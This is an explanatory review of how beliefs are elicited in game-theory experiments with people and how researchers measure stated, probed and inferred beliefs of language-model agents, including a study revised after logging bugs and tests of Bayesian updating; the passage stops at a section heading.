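# Measuring the beliefs of language-model agents in strategic games

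## What is a belief in a game, and how is it measured in people?

Game theory is the study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the other players do. Chess, an auction and a price war between two shops are all games in this sense. Players often have to act on a guess about what the others will do. Researchers now put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into such games and try to find out what the models expect of their opponents and whether their moves follow from those expectations. Many of the tools come from experimental economics, where researchers have studied the same questions in people for more than thirty years.

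### Games, beliefs and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Players choose once in a one-shot game, while in a repeated game they face the same choice in every round, so a strategy must specify an action for every possible history of play.

Players in a game usually lack some information. When two players move at the same time, neither sees the other's action, and card players cannot see each other's hands. A player may also not know which of several strategies an opponent follows, or which of several payoff tables the opponent has. Each of these possibilities is called an opponent type.

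A belief is a probability distribution over something the player cannot observe. A first-order belief is about what the opponent will do, and a second-order belief is about what the opponent believes. A player can use a first-order belief to calculate the expected payoff of each action, and the action with the highest expected payoff is the best response to that belief.

Hide-and-seek is a convenient example. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) define it as a zero-sum game for two: the seeker wins if both make the same choice, and the hider wins if their choices differ. Suppose the seeker gains 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise, with the hider's payoffs reversed. A seeker who thinks the hider will choose action 1 with probability 0.7 expects

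0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4

from action 1, and −0.4 from action 2. The best response is action 1. A hider who holds the same 0.7 forecast about the seeker faces the same numbers with the signs swapped. Action 1 is worth −0.4 to the hider, who should choose action 2.

An observer who sees only that the seeker chose action 1 learns very little about the seeker's belief, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same move. Even to conclude that the forecast was at least one half, the observer must assume that the seeker best responds, which is often what a researcher wants to test.

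In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice gives no information about their beliefs. In the laboratory, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) used payoffs of 51 each if both players cooperated, 39 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 63 for the defector and 22 for the cooperator. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, defecting has an expected payoff of 63p + 39(1 − p) and cooperating has an expected payoff of 51p + 22(1 − p). The difference is 17 − 5p, which is always at least 12. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it is the best response to every possible belief.

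Unknown preferences cause a similar difficulty in games without a dominant action. In *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, Schotter and Trevino (2013) recount Charles Manski's argument about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. Two proposers can make identical offers with very different combinations of preferences and beliefs. For example, one may be generous while the other fears rejection, and researchers cannot tell which is which from the offers alone. They are therefore interested in elicitation, which is any procedure for getting a player to report a belief.

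### Updating a belief

Beliefs should change when evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. In odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a hider is one of two types, and the seeker starts with 1:1 odds between them. Type A chooses action 1 two thirds of the time, and type B chooses it one third of the time. If the hider chooses action 1, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of type A become 2:1 and its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

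The seeker still has to turn this belief about types into a forecast of the next action. The chance of action 1 next time is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56. Matching on action 1 is now worth about +0.11, much less than the 2/3 might suggest.

An observation that is equally likely under two hypotheses should not change their relative odds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as long as nobody defects, an opponent who always cooperates looks exactly like one who cooperates until the first defection and then punishes forever. Aoyagi and colleagues found that experienced players still held quite different beliefs about their opponents. The researchers point to this problem, since the histories that would distinguish the common strategies rarely occur.

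### Paying for honest reports

A player asked for a probability may answer carelessly or deliberately distort the answer. Economists therefore often pay players for accuracy using a scoring rule, which is a formula that sets the payment from the reported probability and the outcome. A rule is proper if a player who wants the highest average payment does best by reporting the probability they actually hold.

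The standard example is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier derived in 1950 to encourage honest weather forecasts. For a report r that an event will occur, it pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event occurs and 1 − r² if it does not. If the player's true belief is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²].

The slope of the expected payment with respect to r is 2(p − r), so the expected payment is highest at r = p, when the player reports their actual belief. Under a linear rule that pays r if the event occurs and 1 − r otherwise, a player with a belief of 0.7 would instead earn the most on average by reporting 1.

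The quadratic rule encourages truthful reports only from players who care solely about their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will move the report towards one half, where the two possible payments are closer together. The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed in 2013, avoids this problem by rewarding players with a higher or lower chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of a larger or smaller payment. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize should report truthfully, whatever their attitude to risk.

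Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this theory with a question whose right answer they knew. They told students the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, for instance eight in ten, and then asked them to report that chance. Everyone heard that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report, while another did not.

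The students with the extra information gave a false report 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% in the group without it. When the true probability was not one half, the gap was wider, at 52.8% against 20.3%, and more than half of the informed group's false reports on those questions lay between the true probability and one half.

The payoff table shows why a student might be tempted to report a chance closer to 50%. If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% wins with probability 91% if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue, or 83% overall. Gaining 15 percentage points in the bad case can look attractive when the overall chance falls by only one. One participant noticed that answering 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was, and mostly gave that answer.

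Distortions of this size can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women if participants did not see the detailed incentives, but the difference disappeared if they did. The practical lesson for anyone designing an elicitation is to tell participants that honest reporting is in their financial interest, without showing them the detailed incentives. Even without those details, about a fifth of reports were wrong when students only had to repeat a figure they had just been given.

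### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

A stated belief is the probability or prediction a player gives when asked. Researchers usually check it by testing whether the player's action is a best response to it. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), pairs of students played a two-action game 60 times and forecast their opponent's move before each round. For one player, Green was the best choice whenever the opponent's chance of choosing Green was above 0.4.

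Players best responded to their stated beliefs almost 75% of the time. Earlier researchers, who had no reports of players' beliefs, had assumed that players expect the opponent's past average or last move. Best responses to these assumed beliefs matched players' choices only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random play. Stated beliefs also changed far more from round to round than a running average does. Although they explained players' choices better, they predicted the opponent slightly worse than the running average did, by the measure the experiment used for payment.

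Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had subjects play 14 one-shot games of three actions each. The subjects failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did, as if they reasoned about the opponent's incentives when asked for a forecast and then neglected that reasoning when choosing. (Economists often measure such depth in levels, a scheme known as level-k reasoning.) Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, also used one-shot games with three actions, but found that 67.2% of choices across ten games were best responses. The rate was somewhat higher in games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Manski and Neri (2013), in *First- and second-order subjective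 expectations in strategic decision-making*, studied hide-and-seek, perhaps the simplest game in this literature, and found that 89% of choices were best responses.

Simplicity seems to help, but chance explains part of the pattern, because a random choice is right half the time with two actions and only a third of the time with three. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, used four actions to lower the chance rate to 25%.

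| Study | Setting | Best responses to stated beliefs | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | Hide-and-seek, two actions | 89% | 50% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | Two actions, 60 rounds | almost 75% | 50% |
| Wolff and Folli | Four boxes, against past players' choices | about 68% | 25% |
| Rey-Biel | One-shot, three actions | 67% | 33% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | One-shot, three actions | 52% | 33% |

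Rey-Biel's 67% is as good as Nyarko and Schotter's 75% when each is compared with the rate expected from random choice. Both are about halfway from that rate to perfect consistency. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects are little more than a quarter of the way.

Wolff and Folli studied why people's actions don't always match their reported beliefs. They asked 55 participants to pick one of four labelled boxes, with a prize if their choice differed from that of a randomly drawn participant in an earlier experiment. They expected actions and beliefs to agree more often when people saw more of the earlier choices, but this made no difference on average. They suggest that a person may hold a range of possible probabilities and draw one each time the question comes up, so that the action is based on one draw and the reported belief on another. For example, a football fan might put the home team's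 chances at 60% while accepting a bet and at 33% on the way home, having learned nothing in between.

Wolff and Folli asked people for the same belief twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information, and people often gave different answers. Some of the belief-action gap, the difference between what players do and the best response to their own beliefs, therefore comes from measuring a belief that changes from moment to moment. So a best-response rate of 70% does not mean that people ignore their beliefs 30% of the time. If so, people should act on confident beliefs more consistently, but the evidence conflicts. Schotter and Trevino describe one experiment in which people followed forecasts above 85% more consistently than less confident ones, and note that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found the opposite.

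### Beliefs in repeated games

Repeating a game makes beliefs harder to form, since the opponent may have a plan that depends on everything that has happened so far. Repetition also makes beliefs matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating in one round can be worthwhile if it leads the opponent to cooperate later. Aoyagi and colleagues compared a version with exactly eight rounds to one that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In every round, they asked players how likely the other player was to cooperate.

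On average, the answers were within one percentage point of the actual cooperation rate in the eight-round game and within two in the open-ended one. Players who cooperated in round one when the other player defected then lowered their forecast by more than 40 points on average.

After both players had cooperated in each of the first seven rounds, players in the open-ended game put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round eight above 95%. In the eight-round game, players with the same history put it below 60%. Players who only extrapolated from past moves would have given the same answer in both games, so these players were evidently considering how the last round changes the other side's incentives. But they did not think quite far enough ahead, and their forecasts for round seven, when cooperation had already begun to collapse, were 13 points too high.

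Most players' strategies were also optimal, or nearly so, given their beliefs. This finding is less direct than the others because Aoyagi and colleagues had to estimate beliefs about whole strategies from the round-by-round forecasts, assuming Bayesian updating, and compared each strategy only with a fixed list of alternatives. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked subjects directly for their beliefs about strategies and similarly found that most chose strategies that performed well given those beliefs.

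### When asking changes the play

These methods assume that asking players about their beliefs does not change how they play. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) showed that it can. In their game, the row player earned 19 units for choosing Up when the opponent chose Left, 1 unit for choosing Down when the opponent chose Right, and nothing otherwise. The opponent earned 1 unit whenever the row player earned nothing. Pairs played 36 rounds under one of three conditions: no questions about beliefs, a simple unpaid guess at the opponent's next move, or a probability report with a quadratic scoring rule.

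The scoring rule changed the behavior of the row players but not of their opponents, whose payoffs were even. Asking for a simple guess made no significant difference. Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that the large payoff attracts players automatically, and that having to state a careful probability makes them stop and consider what the opponent is likely to do. The effect faded with experience, as players without the scoring rule caught up after perhaps twenty rounds.

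They also warn that if much of a player's thinking is unconscious, a stated belief is the player's own estimate of the belief that drives their actions, and may be a poor one. In their data, beliefs inferred statistically from the opponent's past moves could predict a player's choices better than the player's stated beliefs could. Nyarko and Schotter had found the opposite.

Other experiments, including those of Nyarko and Schotter and of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, have found that asking about beliefs has little or no effect on play. The risk of changing play seems greatest when a tempting payoff conflicts with careful reasoning. As a precaution, Aoyagi and colleagues let their subjects play four complete repeated games before mentioning beliefs. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, ran extra sessions without questions and found that the questions had altered play in one of eight games,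 a coordination game in which each player preferred a different outcome.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Healy's experiments are also among the most thorough attempts to measure second-order beliefs. For a first-order belief, Healy looked for the probability at which a player was indifferent between a bet on the opponent's action and a lottery with known odds. A player who would swap the bet for any lottery with more than a 70% chance of winning, but for none with less, believes the opponent will take that action with probability 0.7. A second-order belief is harder to measure because it is a distribution over the opponent's possible probabilities. Healy simplified the task by asking each player to give a best guess of the belief the opponent had reported, with a prize for a correct guess, and then to state the probability that the guess was right. Manski and Neri had asked for more detail in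 their hide-and-seek experiment, where hiders divided their probability among six ranges in which the seeker's forecast might lie.

Healy also asked players how much they valued each outcome, including what the opponent would receive, which helps explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. About half of those who cooperated were acting consistently with their reported values and beliefs. Many others reported values that made defection dominant and cooperated anyway. Mistaken beliefs can't explain that choice, because defection was best for them whatever they expected the opponent to do. Healy suggests that they valued the act of cooperating itself. In another game, many players were nearly certain that the opponent would take a dominant action and still did not best respond, perhaps because doing so risked a very low payoff if they were wrong. Such failures to best respond became much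 rarer when one player moved first and the other saw the move before choosing.

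## How is a language model's belief measured, and do the measures agree?

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To have a model play a game, a researcher writes the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far into the prompt and asks for the next move. The answer contains only a move. To measure the model's belief, researchers can ask it for a probability, ask it to predict the opponent's next action, train a probe on its internal activations, or infer the belief from its choices.

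### Asking for a probability

To measure a model's belief, the researcher keeps the game prompt and replaces the final question with one about that belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, showed models the payoffs and history of a two-action game and asked for the opponent's most likely policy, with a probability for each action. When the hidden fact came from a short list, such as the possible numbers on an opponent's card, they used the probability that the model gave to each number as its next token. A probability that the model states is different from the probability it gives to a token, since a model can be almost certain to write "70%".

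Games make such reports easy to score because the researcher knows the hidden fact. In the board game used in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a player wins by capturing whichever enemy piece currently holds royal status, which may not be the original king. The opponent is a program with a fixed policy, so if a model's reports get worse as the game goes on, the cause cannot be an improving opponent.

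Asking a model for its estimate assumes that it would use the same estimate when it moves. One reason to doubt this is the earlier finding, cited by Sobotka and colleagues, that models give plausible explanations of their answers that have little to do with how they produced them. Being asked may also prompt the model to do reasoning it would not have done during play, as seems to have happened with Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's human subjects. Whether a reported probability guides a decision has to be tested separately, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does.

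### Asking for a predicted action

A researcher can also ask the model to predict the opponent's next move and then choose its own. The prediction involves no numbers, and the researcher can check it against what the opponent does in the next round. But it leaves out how confident the model is, and the best response may depend on that.

A model can also make correct predictions from a wrong idea of the opponent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, different strategies can produce the same moves until a player defects. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) used fixed game histories and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and found that learning to predict the opponent is distinct from learning to report beliefs.

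If a model states its prediction before its move in the same answer, it generates the move from text that includes the prediction. The move may then agree with the prediction more often than it would have if the model had not been asked for one.

### Training a probe

A model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations. To build a probe, a researcher first generates many games with known hidden facts and records the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. Sobotka and colleagues chose this position because anything that is to influence the move must be present there. The researcher then fits a linear function

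f(h) = Wh + b

where h is the list of activations, and W and b are numbers chosen so that the output predicts the hidden fact as well as possible. If the target is a probability distribution, a further step turns the outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. The model itself does not change. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on games that played no part in the fitting.

Probes are usually linear because a more flexible one might compute the answer itself from whatever record of the game the activations contain. But even a linear probe can correct errors in the model's estimate. Suppose a model's activations encode an estimate of the opponent's cooperation rate that is always 0.1 too high. Fitting will adjust b to remove the error, and the probe will output accurate estimates that the model never had. A probe therefore gives the best estimate that a linear formula can extract,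 which may be better than any estimate the model uses. Irrelevant context can also change a probe's output, as it did in earlier work described by Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*.

### Working backwards from choices

The last method needs only the moves. The researcher writes down a formula that turns beliefs and payoffs into choice probabilities, and looks for the values that best fit the observed choices. A common formula is the logit response:

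probability of action a = exp(λU(a)) / sum of exp(λU(a′)) over all actions a′

Here U(a) is the expected payoff of action a given the player's belief, and λ measures how sharply choices respond to payoffs. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large λ almost always best responds. If every player chooses by this formula and has correct beliefs about the others' choices, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

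Different combinations of belief and λ can predict the same choices, so the researcher has to assume one to estimate the other. Suppose the seeker in the earlier hide-and-seek example chooses action 1 in 69% of rounds. If the seeker believes the hider will choose action 1 with probability 0.7, the payoff difference is 0.8, and λ = 1 fits the data. If that belief is 0.6, the difference is 0.4, and λ = 2 fits exactly as well.

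A language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next token, can also affect the fitted λ. Temperature enters the formula for token probabilities in the same way that λ enters the formula for actions. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted λ to models that all ran at a temperature of 1. In a later revision, they acknowledge that their estimates mix the models' preferences with the randomness of sampling.

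A model may also play well without any belief about its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), probes showed that a model identified an opponent who moved at random with an accuracy of only 0.26. It still chose the optimal action with probability 0.87, because constant defection is a safe reply to an unpredictable player.

### How models differ from human subjects

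Economists pay people for accurate reports of their beliefs, using a scoring rule to set the payment. A language model cannot spend a prize, so the rule can only be described to it in the prompt, and there is no clear reason to expect that description to make its reports more honest. Sobotka and colleagues asked models for their beliefs without offering a reward. Scoring rules are still useful for grading the answers afterwards.

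A researcher can show a model the same history in two separate runs, asking for a move in one and a belief in the other. Neither question can influence the answer to the other, which removes the problem that Rutström and Wilcox found in people, whose play changed when they had to report probabilities. However, the estimate the model reports in one run may never have existed in the run where it chose its move.

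Sobotka and colleagues took activations from models prompted for a move and trained probes to predict what the models would say if prompted for a belief instead. These probes usually did better than probes trained to predict the truth. This comparison excluded the one target on which the models' stated answers were too poor to be informative. Much of what a model would say about its opponent therefore seems to be present in its activations when it chooses a move, even if nobody asks for its belief.

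The third difference is statistical. A thousand games with one model are closer to one subject playing a thousand times than to a sample of a thousand people. Sobotka and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model gives essentially the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, and all the variation in their data comes from differences between games. A higher temperature produces varied answers, but they still come from one model. Small error bars therefore show only that a result is stable for that model under that prompt, and it may not hold for other models.

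### Comparing stated and internal beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B (70B means 70 billion parameters). All three have open weights, which the study needed because companies do not give outsiders access to the activations of closed models. The models played three kinds of game, with five quantities to infer.

In the repeated matrix games, two players choose between actions A and B, with random payoffs from 0 to 10. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model must infer from up to 30 earlier rounds. The researchers generated those rounds by drawing both players' moves from random strategies, so the model chose only the next move. Another test had no history, and its target was the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge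 that the equilibrium is not a hidden fact in the usual sense, because a player can calculate it from the payoffs.

In Generalized Kuhn Poker, a simplified poker game, three players each receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among players who have not folded wins. The model must infer an opponent's card from the betting.

The Chameleon is a party game in which four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, while the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping detection or, if caught, by guessing the word. So the chameleon tries to infer the secret word, while the other players try to infer who the chameleon is.

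For the matrix games, the researchers trained probes on 65% of 4,000 games, used 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining 20%. They scored estimated distributions by total variation distance. With two actions, this is the absolute difference between an action's estimated and true probabilities, so an estimate of 0.7 has an error of 0.1 if the true probability is 0.6. For cards, words and identities, they counted correct answers.

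Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of the five tests. Internal beliefs also beat random guessing and a baseline that always gives the average or most common answer in the training data. Stated beliefs were sometimes barely better than that baseline, and for the Nash equilibrium they were worse.

The exception was the secret word, where the model's stated beliefs were more accurate than those read from its activations. Here the researchers did not use a trained probe, but measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's own internal vector for each candidate word. An ordinary linear classifier would probably have been hard to use because every list has its own 16 words, so a classifier trained on one list could not be used on another. The researchers' explanation is that the words have no natural order, but linear classifiers do not need ordered categories.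 Because the measure they used is cruder than a trained probe, the exception is weak evidence that the model's words contained more information than its activations did.

The four other results also need some care, because a probe learns from thousands of games with the right answers attached, while the model answers without any practice. To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw history and payoffs, without using the model. They did this for the matrix games, with Llama 3.1 70B as the comparison.

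This predictor was nearly as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, because the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A is already a good estimate. So a lot of the probe's advantage over the model's stated answer in this test may come from training. But the predictor did no better than chance, and the probe did much better, on the Nash equilibrium and on working out which of two types the opponent was. The activations must therefore contain more than a copy of the prompt.

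It is hard to tell how much of a linear probe's success reflects inference by the model. A mixed equilibrium in these games is a ratio of payoff differences, which no weighted sum of payoffs can reproduce. But any network that combines its inputs nonlinearly, even an untrained one, gives the probe more than the raw payoffs to draw on. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network of the same design would help separate this effect from inference.

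Another check measured how many bits it takes to send the correct opponent types to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn the probe. At the best layer, the activations shortened the message by about 46% for Llama, 45% for Qwen3 and 17% for gpt-oss. Information about the opponent is therefore fairly easy to extract from the two larger models and harder to extract from the smallest.

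The overall pattern held when the actions were relabeled and when the games were given realistic settings, with the matrix game recast as a business decision and the chameleon as a corporate spy. The smaller models, however, inferred some facts much less well in these settings. Internal beliefs were also more accurate in most tests of Qwen3 models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

### When models can reason before answering

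The prompts told the three open models to reply with only the answer, and their stated beliefs might improve if they could think first. Sobotka and colleagues also asked three closed models the verbal questions. GPT-5.4 mini answered directly, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write out their reasoning in a scratchpad. The closed models did as well as the best open one or slightly better, and in almost every test the two with a scratchpad were much more accurate. The study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning.

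The difference was clearest when the models had to identify an opponent's type. In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A. In a harder version, each type had one probability for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds, so the model had to keep two tallies and compare both. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to derive the equilibrium strategies before comparing them with the history.

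The larger open models identified the type more than 75% of the time in the easiest version, but accuracy fell below 65% in the version with two colors. This was true of both internal and stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar decline. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, did better with two colors than with one set of probabilities. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the second set gives a player more chances to tell the types apart, and that models can exploit this if they are able to work through the steps. (The reasoning models' beliefs also stayed closer to Bayes' rule over long games, and among these closed models the belief-action gap was narrower but had not disappeared.)

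So stated beliefs have low accuracy partly because the model must answer immediately. Nobody outside the companies can train a probe on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is unknown whether these models' internal beliefs are still more accurate than their stated ones when they reason at length.

### Is decodable information a belief?

Critics can object that a probe finds information, which is not the same as belief. A library, for example, contains the dates of battles without believing anything. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for calling a representation a belief: it should be accurate, coherent with the model's other representations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Feng and colleagues list these standards and conclude that simple probes cannot capture all four.

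Sobotka and colleagues reply that they use the word "belief" as game theorists do. A game has a definite hidden fact that matters for the decision, so they take accuracy as the main test. They define an internal belief as the estimate that a linear formula can recover just before the model acts. The definition does not require the model to use that estimate, because they want to test whether it does.

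The critic could still object that the model may act on some other, richer representation that the probe captures only in part. Sobotka and colleagues answer that, even then, the model had an accurate estimate available and failed to use it. They argue that the estimate is available because each component that reads a layer's activations begins with the same kind of linear operation as the probe.

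This supports the claim that useful information goes unused. It is weaker support for the claim that the model "has" that information, because the right linear operation is one of a vast number of possible ones, and the probe found it using labelled examples that the model never received. Sobotka and colleagues warn against using the accuracy of internal and stated beliefs to infer which of them drives the model's actions. The comparison shows that more information about the opponent can be recovered from the activations than from a quick answer, but it does not show that the model knows more than it says.

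### A study that reversed its own results

The measurements so far assume that the recorded answers are the model's own. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that many of the answers recorded in their study were not the models' own. The first version, from March 2026, covered 1,855 games between seven models. The revision, retitled *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, withdraws most of the original conclusions.

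The main game was Strategic Claim. Each of two players privately receives a value from 1 to 6, announces a number that should be at least as high as that value, and decides how high the other player's claim must be before challenging it. A player bluffs by claiming more than their value. The first version reported that the models' bluffing converged to equilibrium over ten rounds, and presented this as a sign that the models were updating their beliefs about each other.

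| Question | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| How often should a player with a value of 1 to 3 bluff in equilibrium? | 34% of the time | Two thirds of the time |
| Do models converge to equilibrium? | Yes, to within 4% | No; the rate moves between 48% and 64% |
| How does Kimi K2 play the prisoner's dilemma? | It times its defections strategically | 78% of its recorded moves came from empty answers |
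| What does rewording the rules do? | Bluffing stops | Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changes; GPT-4o-mini bluffs about eight times as often |
| Are models that judge a partner's confidence well worse at the bluffing game? | Yes, with a correlation of −0.95 | The data cannot answer this |

The worst error came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Some models reason at length before they reply, and this hidden reasoning counted towards the limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2 ran out of tokens and returned nothing in 1,274 of its 1,280 turns in Strategic Claim, and GPT-5-mini did so in 1,101. The software gave no warning and recorded each empty answer as a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff. These default claims lowered the average bluffing rate to 34.4% by the last two rounds, almost exactly the equilibrium rate that Pechon-Elkins and Chun expected.

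That expected rate was also wrong. The first version used payoffs that differed from the actual game's, and it confused the bluffing rate on low values with the overall bluffing rate. In the correct equilibrium, players bluff two thirds of the time when their value is low. Low values come up half the time, so the overall rate is one third.

Empty answers caused different errors in other games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded them as defections, and a model that always defects against cooperative opponents scores very well. In an auction, it filled in the equilibrium bid, so Kimi K2 appeared to bid perfectly even though almost 89% of its answers were unusable. Even models that had answered every question were affected, because beating opponents that returned empty answers had raised their ratings in the bluffing game. These errors are why the correlation in the table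 did not hold. Only four models had valid data on both skills, too few for any correlation to reach statistical significance in the test the researchers used.

The result on prompt wording had a separate cause, a bug in the analysis program. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described Strategic Claim in three ways, as a story about claims and challenges, as a formal mechanism, and as a bare list of payoffs. For the last two, the program looked for moves in a field that did not exist and so reported a bluffing rate of zero. The corrected rates for GPT-4o-mini are 8% with the story, 67% with the formal description and 65% with the bare payoffs. Claude Haiku's rate is between 58% and 59% with all three.

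The researchers do not attribute GPT-4o-mini's change to the story alone, because only that version contained the word "bluff" and only the other two displayed the range of legal claims above the player's own value. Each condition also had only ten games. But the direction of the change is clear enough to be a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from choices. GPT-4o-mini faced the same payoffs each time, so anyone fitting a model of its reasoning would have to attribute the jump to a change in its beliefs or in λ.

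Even with the invalid answers removed, quantal response equilibrium predicted new bluffing decisions less well than the assumption that each model bluffs at a fixed rate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore no longer treat λ as evidence that a model responds to expected payoffs, and they have dropped their comparison of λ with human values.

### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found an even larger effect from a smaller change. They had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma after reading a short persona describing a strategic player who wants to maximize their payoff. The persona was written as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, with the same meaning each time. They ran each condition 30 times.

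When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one. Part of this gap may arise because one player's defection can provoke the other's. But format also mattered against an opponent that always cooperated. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the persona in a table than in prose. This is the largest possible difference, since defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3.

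The same change of format produced a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format does not matter, even after many runs.

Changing how the history of play was presented had a smaller effect, usually shifting cooperation by less than 10 points. This is mildly reassuring for belief research, because the history is the evidence that models have to learn from. But Ye and colleagues measured only cooperation and payoffs in this game, so we don't know whether reading a bulleted list would also have changed GPT-5.2's forecasts of its partner's moves.

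## Do language models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires?

A player in a repeated game gets new evidence about the opponent in every round, so researchers can check how a model updates its beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. To check the updates, they usually need a likelihood, which is the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. Studies get their likelihoods from very different sources, so their results are harder to compare than they seem.

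### An example with two types

Suppose the opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays action A with probability 0.8, and type 2 plays it with probability 0.4. The player starts with even odds and then sees A, A and B.

Type 1 is twice as likely as type 2 to play A (0.8/0.4 = 2) and only a third as likely to play B (0.2/0.6 = 1/3). Each observation multiplies the odds of type 1 by its likelihood ratio:

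1:1 → 2:1 → 4:1 → 4:3

The probability of type 1 rises from 50% to 67%, then to 80%, and then falls to 57%. The player would also have reached 57% if the B had come first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Updates are easier to compare in logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. In natural logarithms, each A adds 0.69 to the log-odds of type 1, and the B subtracts 1.10. An A adds the same 0.69 in round 30 as in round 1, but it changes the probability much less once the player is nearly certain. It raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises 99% only to 99.5%.

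### Coherence and slope

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation over many observations between the player's changes in log-odds and the correct changes. The correct change for each observation is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The coefficient is 1 if the player's changes are always in proportion to the correct ones, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

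If a player always moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires, the actual changes in its log-odds still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. After A, A and B, this player's log-odds are 0.14 instead of 0.29, a probability of 54% instead of 57%. Researchers detect the shortfall by plotting the actual changes against the correct ones and measuring the slope of the best-fitting line, which is 1 for a Bayesian and 0.5 for this player.

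The two statistics are related:

slope = coefficient × (spread of actual changes / spread of correct changes)

A slope below 1 can therefore come from small belief changes or erratic ones. For example, if a player's changes have three times the standard deviation of the correct changes but a correlation of only 0.2 with them, the slope is 0.6.

Both statistics also don't account for where a belief starts. A player who starts at 90% for type 1 without good reason, and then updates correctly on A, A and B, will end at 92% and get a perfect score on both.

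Imran and colleagues took the likelihoods from the model itself, using the probability it gave to the evidence under each hypothesis. Their test therefore measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, and a model with mistaken ideas about the evidence could still pass. They found that larger models were more consistent.

### Updating over a long game

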